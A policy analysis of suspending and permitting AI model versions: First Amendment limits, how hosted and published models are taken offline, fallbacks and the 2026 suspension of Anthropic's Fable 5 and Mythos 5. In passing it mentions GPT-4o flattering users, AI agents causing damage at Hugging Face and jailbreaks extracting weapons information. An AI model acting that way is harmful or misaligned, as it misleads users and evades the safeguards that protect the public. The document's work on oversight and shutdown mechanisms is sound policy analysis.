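A developer could argue that suspending a chatbot violates the First Amendment, because the chatbot's answers are speech or because its users have a right to receive them. The law is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech but allowed the company to assert its users' rights.

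If a model's answers are protected speech, suspending the model resembles censorship in advance, which US courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required censors to approve films before anyone showed them. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, go to court quickly or let the film run, and get a prompt decision from a judge. An order that blocked a film for 45 days before a court could review it would almost certainly fail that test.

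The best reply is that a regulator would be suspending Wren 3.1 for what it does, such as breaking into hospital networks, not for any opinions in its output. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data, a concern unrelated to what people said on the app.

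A version permit also restrains less speech than a company license would. If Wren 3.1 were suspended, users could still discuss politics, religion or medicine with Wren 3.

This reply is weaker when the danger comes from what the model says. If a jailbreak gets Wren 3.1 to explain how to make a nerve agent, the government is objecting to information, and a court might demand proof that no narrower measure would work. Suspending the model only until a classifier blocks those answers would be easier to defend than shutting it down for good. An order based on the political content of Wren's answers should be illegal under any permit law. Congress could also reduce the risk of losing in court by letting a judge review a provisional order within about a week.

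### Could officials punish critics and protect friends?

A president could use suspension powers to hurt a company or control its models' output. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center fears that officials could make secret demands about a model's content before allowing its release.

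The center concedes that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it offers no direct evidence that the order was retaliation. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was part of that dispute. The center accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models, if it comes with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule an order.

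The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and explain the nature of any redactions. Congress would get each order within three days and a general report twice a year. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders or refusals to lift an order, so Wren 3.1 could be suspended for 45 days without any official public explanation. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, but can reject the advice. Publishing that advice, with sensitive details removed, would make it harder to hide that an order was purely political. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only a report to Congress.

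A congressional override would be a limited check on suspensions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It must pass a law, which the president can veto, so overruling a determined president would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could instead make every suspension order expire after a fixed period unless it voted to extend the order, but then deadlock in Congress could let a dangerous model back online. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal would be more reliable.

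Courts are much less help when a regulator favors a developer by leaving its model alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Wren's developer could therefore challenge its own suspension but could not make the regulator suspend Heron, even if Heron had the same flaw. A permit law should require the regulator to give every comparable model the test that Wren 3.1 failed, publish the results, and explain any decision to leave another failing model on the market.

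## Can a suspended model be taken out of use, and at what cost?

A developer can take a model offline within hours if the weights are only on its own servers and those of a few business partners. If it has published the weights, a regulator can stop companies from selling access, but people can keep running the copies they have downloaded. In both cases, users who lose access have to switch to something else, which may be less capable or have the same fault.

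### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a model can be taken out of use. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the government's letter arrived. Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to the older Opus 4.8.

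Customers could also reach Fable 5 through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered it through its own Bedrock service and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operated. Anthropic needed Amazon's help to end access through Bedrock. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A permit should require the developer to keep a current list of resellers, so nobody has to work out in an emergency whom to call.

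Some routes to a suspended model are easy to miss. A customer's software may request "the latest Wren" instead of Wren 3.1, or reach the model through another company's product. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to search for such connections and record when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one.

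The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is too lenient when a company misses a route to a suspended model. If a technical defect left the model running somewhere, the company would not be in violation as long as it fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That grace period makes sense for a paperwork error but not for an emergency order.

Stopping a model also interrupts work in progress, and AWS advertised that Fable 5 could work for extended periods without intervention. Suppose an agent running on Wren 3.1 is moving 10,000 hospital appointments to a new calendar, and the developer stops it after 6,000. Staff may not know which calendar to trust. The developer should refuse new tasks immediately but give running tasks a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point and record their progress.

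If the agents themselves are the danger, the developer should stop them at once and cancel any passwords and access keys they hold. A program that an agent has started on someone else's server can keep running after the model stops.

### Keeping evidence and proving compliance

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system ran). Investigators need the weights to reproduce the fault, and the developer needs them to repair it. They may also need users' conversations, but the bill doesn't specify whether telemetry includes these.

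AWS, like Anthropic, keeps Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the 19-day suspension had lasted five weeks, routine deletion could have erased every conversation from the three days before it. An order should pause deletion only of records related to the fault, since conversations can contain medical details and trade secrets.

The company would then have to notify users and confirm to the homeland security secretary that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. A script like Willison's can show only that the advertised name no longer works. The same weights could still be running under another name, so inspectors should check hashes on the servers and get confirmation from each reseller.

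### Copies the developer doesn't control

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that a shutdown power works fully only for closed models that a vendor hosts. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight (70 billion × 4 ÷ 8), so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

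| Where the model runs | Whom a regulator could order to stop | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Stolen copies |
| A cloud reseller | The developer and the reseller | Routes that both overlooked |
| A customer's own servers, under contract | The customer | Copies the customer hides or forgets |
| A commercial host of published weights | Each host | Hosts in other countries |
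| Private computers | Each owner, if anyone can find them | Nearly all copies |

Suspending a permit would still limit the use of a model whose weights have been published. Many businesses don't want to run a large model themselves, so they pay a host such as Together AI. A regulator could forbid hosts from offering Wren 3.1, order sharing platforms to remove the download, and stop banks and hospitals from using it in their products. That would probably end most commercial use in the country, but a criminal with a private copy could ignore it. Suspension is therefore much more useful when a published model harms its own users, such as by giving bad medical advice, than when it helps attackers.

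The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a model they did not develop, but its revenue threshold would exclude most of these hosts. It also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The homeland security secretary could change the definition of a covered company, but would first have to consider how developers make their weights available.

Some developers let large customers run a closed model on the customers' own hardware. A developer could encrypt the model's weights and require a new digital key every 24 hours. Withholding the key would then stop every licensed copy within a day. But a failure in the key system would also stop every copy, and a skilled customer might extract the weights.

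National borders also limit what an order can do. The US government could shut down Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic is an American company. It could not switch off a model on a Chinese company's servers, though it could restrict the company's app and forbid American businesses from buying access.

Countries that depend on foreign models can lose access to them through another government's decision. The UK hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. A British regulator could suspend an American model in Britain but could not restore one that Washington had switched off.

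Maldonado concludes that before restricting a closed US model, the government should have to show that open or foreign models lack the same capability. Otherwise, users may move to models that no American authority can patch or switch off. That risk is a good reason to check what else is available, but the requirement shouldn't be absolute, because one reckless developer could then prevent the government from restricting any model with a dangerous ability by publishing another that has it. A hosted model may also be easier to use or cheaper than a downloaded one, so stopping it can still reduce the number of attackers.

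### Falling back to an older version

An earlier version is a good replacement if an update introduced the fault, but it helps little if it has the same fault. OpenAI's return to the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025 worked because the model's excessive flattery was new.

Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5, was one of the models that Anthropic found could do everything in Amazon's report. Moving users to it could therefore have made people safer only if the jailbreak would also have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 couldn't do.

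The fallback model also has to remain available. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), about four months after releasing it. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that Anthropic was retiring Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on June 15, three days after Fable 5 went offline. A business that relied on Fable 5 and had chosen either one as its backup would have lost its main model and its backup within days.

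Under a version permit, anyone could return to Wren 3 only if it had its own valid permit. If the developer let that permit lapse once customers had moved to Wren 3.1, there would be no legal fallback. To keep Wren 3 ready, the developer would have to store its weights, keep its permit current, protect it against newly discovered jailbreaks and have a plan for loading it onto enough servers.

### Who lost access in June 2026

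Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them had probably never used it. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, judged that the suspension probably had little effect on large businesses, because most had not yet built anything important on a three-day-old model. It warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

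Some customers complained of losses, including Legion LegalTech, which sued. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight while doing vital research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He did not say that any patient had missed treatment, and the research had probably begun with other tools. His complaint is better evidence that hospitals adopt new models quickly than that losing this one caused harm.

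An older failure better illustrates the effects of deeper dependence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed appointments and operations. Suspending a model could stop every service built on it at once, though it would not crash a hospital's computers. Hospitals that had bought software from different companies could still lose services at the same time if those companies all used Wren 3.1.

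### Users' reactions to losing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work. In January it gave 15 days' notice that it would retire the model again, and it did so on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o, but that was hundreds of thousands of people.

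*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest campaign. In 402 of them, or 27 percent, users expressed emotional attachment to the model. Others described practical losses, including prompts and routines they had spent a long time adapting to GPT-4o. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examined a larger collection of posts, also found complaints about short notice, the pace of retirement and replacements that weren't ready.

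These posts came from people angry enough to join a campaign, so they can't show how most users felt. But they suggest that a regulator who suspends a popular model will face pressure to restore it, possibly for reasons that have little to do with safety. OpenAI had once had to correct GPT-4o for flattering its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that attachment to a model can be a safety concern if it leads people to oppose the model's retirement. A regulator should help people who depend on a chatbot through the change, but should not count their attachment as evidence that the model is safe.

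### When the replacement is less safe

Suspending a model can lead to deaths if its replacement performs worse. Suppose hospitals use Wren 3.1 to check prescriptions, and it catches 95 percent of dangerous errors while Wren 3 catches 90 percent. If doctors make 8,000 such errors in a month, returning to Wren 3 would let 400 more through. The regulator should compare that harm with the expected harm of leaving Wren 3.1 in service. It would have to make the same comparison before taking Waymo's relatively safe cars off city streets.

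Cybersecurity experts made a similar argument about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an open letter, writing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Nusca, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*, 2026). Nearly 150 people signed it, including its organizer, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Defenders use these models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Hospitals and water treatment plants are among the services at risk from AI-assisted attacks, according to OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

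But the signers also argued that other models could do what had alarmed officials. If so, defenders could keep doing that work with the models that remained. Fable 5's classifiers had already blocked many requests to find vulnerabilities and sent them to Opus 4.8, so its loss mattered less to defenders than the signers suggested. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because Anthropic considers it better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Even the first organizations to get it back waited two weeks.

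### Throttling and other partial measures

Many of these costs would be smaller if officials could restrict a model without switching it off. The Kill Switch Act lists several ways to do this.

| Measure in the bill | How it might apply to Wren 3.1 | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Block accounts that ask about hospital networks | Attackers open new accounts |
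| Throttle the model's speed, access or computing power | Limit each account to 100 requests an hour | A single answer is dangerous |
| Disable or restrict a capability | Stop the model from running code | The danger doesn't depend on running code |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | Send hospitals to Wren 3 | Wren 3 has the same fault |
| Suspend or shut down the model | Take Wren 3.1 offline for everyone | People can run their own copies |

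Throttling works best against attacks that need many attempts. If breaking into a network takes 50,000 requests, an attacker limited to 10,000 an hour needs five hours. At 100 an hour, the same attack takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, which gives the developer time to notice. An attacker with 100 accounts could still finish in five hours, so the developer would also have to detect accounts that work together.

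The bill would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, but the secretary would only have to consider requiring the ability to throttle a model or disable a capability. The bill describes the graded measures as a response to a credible risk of an incident, but it lets officials issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. A company might therefore have to build a throttle that officials couldn't order it to use until after an incident. A permit should let officials order the milder measures on evidence of risk alone.

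Fable 5 already switched to Opus 4.8 for some topics, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Officials could have asked Anthropic to widen this restriction while the company worked on the jailbreak. More harmless coding requests would have failed, but people could have kept using Fable 5 to draft contracts or analyze sales.

Restricting access by user also helps, but only if the developer can tell its users apart. Mythos 5 returned first to roughly 100 vetted American institutions, which Maldonado takes as proof that narrower options existed from the start. She is probably right that a full shutdown was avoidable, but choosing those institutions on the night of June 12 would have been difficult. A permit could require the developer to keep a list of verified hospitals, utilities and security teams that could retain access if the fault posed little danger when they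 used the model.

### Notice and continuity plans

Advance notice lets customers finish their work and test a replacement. When OpenAI retires a model, it can offer organizations *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which keeps some older models available for a limited period. A regulator can rarely allow that much time, because announcing that a dangerous model will be withdrawn in two weeks also gives attackers a reason to use it before then. Two weeks' notice may be reasonable if the problem is a missing report and there is no sign of immediate danger. After a critical jailbreak, public access should end immediately, though verified hospitals might get a few more days.

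Customers can prepare for a suspension. Forrester recommends listing every process that depends on a particular model, testing fallbacks and asking suppliers which models their products contain. It adds that buying a foreign model as the only alternative would merely replace one government's control with another's. Greenberg Traurig notes that a business may also need to check its contracts, data rules and industry regulations before sending work to another model. A hospital that leaves those checks until the suspension could have a working replacement that it isn't yet allowed to use.

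This preparation costs money, and Maldonado calls the extra systems a tax on productivity that falls hardest on the organizations using AI most seriously. But hospitals also need a backup for ordinary outages, so a suspension power adds only part of this cost. For life-critical services, a regulator could require a drill twice a year in which the hospital turns off Wren 3.1 for an hour and works with Wren 3 or without AI.

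## Are version permits better than the alternatives?

A version permit is better than most alternatives at stopping one faulty model quickly, under rules the developer knows in advance. It does less to control what a developer does before release than a company license does, and it costs more to run than recalls or lawsuits. Critics argue that developers replace their models too quickly for permits to work, and recent release dates partly support this argument.

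### Five ways to control a dangerous model

Instead of issuing version permits, a government could license the developer, order dangerous models offline without a permit system, rely on recalls, or leave the matter to lawsuits and insurance.

| | Speed | Who must prove what | What it deters | Cost to small developers | Fit with frequent updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version permit | Hours to suspend, but days to months to approve a version | The developer shows safety to get the permit, and the regulator must justify a suspension | Releasing a version without enough testing | High, unless the law exempts them | Poor if every change needs approval, better if tests decide |
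| Company license | Hours to suspend, though officials may hesitate to stop every product | The developer shows it is competent, and the regulator must justify a suspension | Dishonesty and careless practices throughout the company | High, unless the law exempts them | Good |
| Emergency order without a permit | Hours | The government must justify the order | Little, if officials publish no standard | None until an order arrives | Good |
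| Recall | Days if the company agrees, years if it refuses | The government must show a defect | Selling a product with a known defect | Low until something goes wrong | Good |
| Liability with insurance | Years | The injured person must show fault or a defect, and that it caused the harm | Harm that victims can trace and the company can afford to pay for | Depends on the insurance premium | Good |

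Recalls work well when the company cooperates, as Waymo usually has. If a company refuses, its product stays in use while the government builds a case. In April 2023 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked ARC Automotive to recall 67 million air bag inflators that the agency believed could explode. ARC refused, and in July 2024 NHTSA was still revising its preliminary finding.

Lawsuits are slower still, but the prospect of paying damages can make a developer careful from the start, without any official having to understand the model. This incentive stops working when the possible damage exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. It would have no financial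 reason to spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger.

Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion would correct this if the insurer priced the risk accurately. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. They would price ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, more accurately because these happen often enough to provide data.

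An emergency order can be as fast as suspending a permit, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls that order a recall, but a company can normally dispute a recall before it has to comply. Such an order deters very little, because a developer can't prepare for a standard nobody has published. A law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would help by defining the danger and setting a procedure, but the government would still have to discover the danger itself or learn of it from the developer's reports.

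### The case for permits

A permit requires the developer to produce the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this approval regulation, in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Either the tests or the veto alone would be weaker. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they expect the regulator to be harder to satisfy than their own managers.

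Carpenter and Ezell also explain why drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a very profitable company depends on the agency's next decision. AI developers release flagship models several times a year, so they would depend on their regulator even more. Wren's developer might hide a bad test result if it expected to deal with the regulator only once, but it would be foolish to do so three months before applying for a permit for Wren 4.

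A permit holder would have to keep showing compliance after release. Experience with drugs suggests that regulators don't always enforce such requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another eight for review. An AI permit should therefore lapse automatically, without anyone having to start a case, if the developer misses a deadline for required tests.

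Another advantage is that the developer would know the conditions beforehand. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, calls the lack of published conditions for the June order a "standing risk premium" on advanced AI, and warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if officials respond by taking the models offline. A permit can state the tests and deadlines, but some uncertainty would remain because someone must still judge how serious a jailbreak is.

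Finally, a regulator could suspend Wren 3.1's permit without shutting down the rest of the company. This is an advantage over company licenses, but not over emergency orders or recalls, which can be just as narrow.

### Amodei's proposal to block dangerous models

On June 10, 2026, two days before the government took Anthropic's models offline, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have a similar power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that requiring companies to disclose their safety practices had been right while the risks were unclear, but that AI now needs binding rules like those for aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could "block or deter" the deployment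 of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also thinks the release of an unsafe model should be "reversed".

This is less than a permit because Amodei proposes requiring the developer to submit to testing, but doesn't propose requiring it to hold an authorization for as long as the model runs. If officials did nothing after the tests, the model could presumably go on sale. The word "deter" also leaves room for a fine instead of a ban, and a developer that paid could leave the model running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's accompanying framework ties fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raises them for repeated violations.

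Amodei compares AI to aviation, but an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft just because the FAA hasn't objected. His lighter version prevents a slow or understaffed office from holding up every release, but it could also let a model reach the public because nobody had time to read its test results.

Amodei limits the proposal to present dangers and says the most powerful future systems may need stricter rules if they come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. Anthropic has since moved toward a narrower power, at least in the draft bill it circulated in October, which would require a federal court to approve suspending a model.

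### Do regulators know enough?

Governments employ far fewer specialists in AI than in older regulated industries. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. A permit office that didn't understand the models might approve dangerous ones, or delay safe ones while it learned about them.

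An AI regulator wouldn't need 60,000 people, because there are thousands of banks but only a handful of leading AI developers. It could also share the work. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could supply methods for evaluating models while other officials handled licensing and enforcement.

The alternatives don't avoid the problem either. Someone has to decide how dangerous a jailbreak is before issuing an emergency order, and a jury may have to decide whether a model caused an injury. In June 2026, White House officials had to judge a jailbreak within hours. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that they lacked the time and the technical background. A permit would at least let the regulator study a model before an emergency.

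Ball would have competing private organizations make these technical judgments under public supervision. An article in Lawfare describes another approach that the executive branch is considering, a single self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every leading developer. A company could appeal the body's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The securities industry already has a body like this, FINRA. The danger is that developers would write lenient rules for themselves. Competing testers have a similar weakness if developers can choose the most lenient one, so the government should assign testers to models.

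### False assurance

Even competent testers can approve a dangerous model, and the public may then trust it more than it deserves. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people. For example, they look for liver damage and can estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of comparable measures for catastrophic AI risks is one of the greatest obstacles to approval. They compare AI safety tests to the financial stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

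A permit can also weaken other protections. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during a procedure. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred his state-law claims that the device was unsafe, because the FDA had approved it. If an AI permit had the same effect, people injured by a fault in Wren that the regulator had missed would lose their right to compensation.

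The law creating the permit could prevent this by stating that approval is no defense in court. The permit should also list the dangers testers checked for, so that a hospital doesn't mistake a pass on biological weapons tests for evidence that the model gives good medical advice. These changes would reduce false assurance but not eliminate it, since most people will never read the permit.

### Would permits protect the largest companies?

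Expensive rules tend to favor companies with larger budgets. Suppose testing for a permit costs $5 million per version. A developer that spends $1 billion a year and releases five versions would pay $25 million, or 2.5 percent of its budget. A startup that spends $50 million and releases two would pay $10 million, or 20 percent.

In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader version of this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same model. They also saw AI companies' lobbying for licenses as an attempt to gain influence over their regulators. Amodei's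 proposal met the same suspicion three years later, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main argument was that licenses are impossible to enforce because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They concluded that licensing the most powerful models would gain a few years at most.

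These two arguments partly conflict, because a license that anyone can ignore gives its holders little protection from competitors. Both could still be true if honest startups obeyed the law and gave up while criminals ignored it. But Kapoor and Narayanan were criticizing licenses to build models. A permit to operate one is easier to enforce against businesses, because they have to advertise their products and sign contracts, although it can't recall published weights. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they still opposed restricting who can have powerful AI and argued for better defenses against misuse.

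A permit law could exempt small developers, or the government could pay for their tests. Exemptions based on spending would become riskier as training got cheaper, since a small company might then build a model as dangerous as today's largest. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing would be especially inadequate if it covered only the largest efforts. Paying for the tests is safer because it keeps small companies' models under review.

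### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the law should focus on large AI developers rather than particular models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This would spare startups and let officials concentrate on a small group, which Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate at five to ten American companies. They leave open what those companies would have to do, listing possibilities that range from publishing information to supervision as strict as a nuclear plant's.

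One of their arguments is that a model is hard to define. If developers must report each new model, the law has to say which changes make a model new, and a developer can exploit any definition. It might call Wren 4 an update to Wren 3, or divide one service among dozens of small models that each fall below the threshold. Under company regulation, Wren's developer would instead report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models. It would also report major decisions as it made them, whether or not it called the result a new model.

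A company can also try to split itself up, for instance by dividing its research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Ball's draft statute counts companies as affiliates if one controls 25 percent or more of the other's voting interests. A version permit can deal with renaming by listing hashes and requiring tests after every change to the weights. Splitting a service among small models is harder to stop, and the permit would have to cover the whole system they form.

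Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about conduct is more damaging to version permits. They think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. A drugmaker that grows careless doesn't normally make the drugs it has already shipped more dangerous, but a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal its training methods, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, all without violating a permit to sell Wren 3.1. The agents that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

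Companies can't be relied on to keep their promises about conduct. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation finds in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. A version permit could require good security for the weights it covers, but extending it to everything a developer does internally would make it a company license.

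Regulating companies also leaves a gap, because if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a company that spent far less than $1 billion could release one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. A version permit could cover that company's model if the law based its threshold on what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such thresholds give developers an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing.

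The two approaches can work together. In banking, regulators supervise the bank and consumer law restricts some of its products. The framework Anthropic published in June also combines the two approaches. It would have developers publish a report on each covered model when they release it, and another every six months on how they manage risk across the company.

### Are models replaced too quickly for permits to matter?

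A permit seems pointless if a version is out of date before anyone can settle a dispute about it. The table shows how long seven recent flagship models remained their developer's newest. Ball's essay gives approximate dates for GPT-5.5 and for Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use.

| Version | Replaced by | Days as the newest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
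| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | About 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | At least 70 |

The median is roughly 75 days, and a contested suspension can easily use up much of that. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. In the earlier example of a March 1 order against Wren 3.1, the first final order would run until July 1, 122 days after the model went offline. Cruise had been without its driverless permits for 413 days when GM gave up on the business.

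Suppose a serious flaw is equally likely to come to light on any of the 75 days that a version is the newest. A 19-day suspension would then outlast that period in about 25 percent of cases (19 ÷ 75), a 45-day suspension in 60 percent, and a 122-day suspension in all of them. A long temporary suspension would often amount to a permanent one for the developer, so the developer needs a hearing within days rather than weeks.

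A suspension still benefits the public even if it outlasts the version's time as the newest. The speed of the shutdown matters most, and it can happen within hours. People also keep using models after newer ones appear. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's newest flagship for 29 days but stayed in ChatGPT for 119. GPT-4o, with several updates, was available there for most of 21 months. A replacement may have the same flaw as the old version, so evidence from one case can be useful in the next.

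The timing objection is much stronger against long reviews before release. Only two of the seven versions were the newest for more than 90 days, which is how long the 2024 Senate bill allowed for a review. If every version waited 90 days, developers could still release models as often as they do now, but customers would usually be at least one version behind. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Drug companies can tolerate that wait because patents protect a successful drug for years afterwards, but an AI developer couldn't tolerate it for a model that is the newest for 75 days.

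Recalls and lawsuits do worse on timing if the company resists. NHTSA spent more than a year on the air bag dispute without reaching a final decision, and a developer could release five or six flagship models in that time. Company licenses do best on timing because the company still exists when the case ends, even if it has replaced the model.

### Did the government create a licensing system in 2026?

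Much of this debate stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when the Trump administration began influencing model releases without a licensing law. It intervened over Mythos in the spring. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the White House had no specific authority to block a model, so Anthropic could theoretically have ignored the intervention. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6 came later.

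The Center for American Progress argues that a series of steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly only after the administration gave it a "green light" on July 8. People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the free-market think tank AEI, describes an "ad hoc licensing regime". Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) concluded that the US still had essentially a licensing regime after the controls on the two models ended. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

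The president's June 2 executive order provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reads the order more broadly, as a promise, and accuses the department of breaking it.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, gave the fullest defense of the June order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks presented it as a last resort. If that is accurate, officials were responding to one emergency and not setting up a system of approvals. They also had no law written for this purpose, and waiting for Congress could have left the flaw open for months.

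Hyperdimensional identifies a problem with this defense. About five weeks before the June 2 order, Sacks had described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similar in capability to Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Sacks could answer that nobody had yet shown a comparable failure in GPT-5.5's safeguards. But then the standard would be the condition of a model's safeguards, which would not explain the limits on GPT-5.6, because nobody had reported that its safeguards were broken either.

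Ball accepts part of the administration's position. He thinks companies now need the government's explicit approval in practice. He writes that he "can't pretend to be mad about this", because models this powerful affect the authority of the state. He still wants Congress to pass a law that restrains officials as well as companies, though not an "FDA for AI". Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to work on policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his later views come from someone with a stake in the rules.

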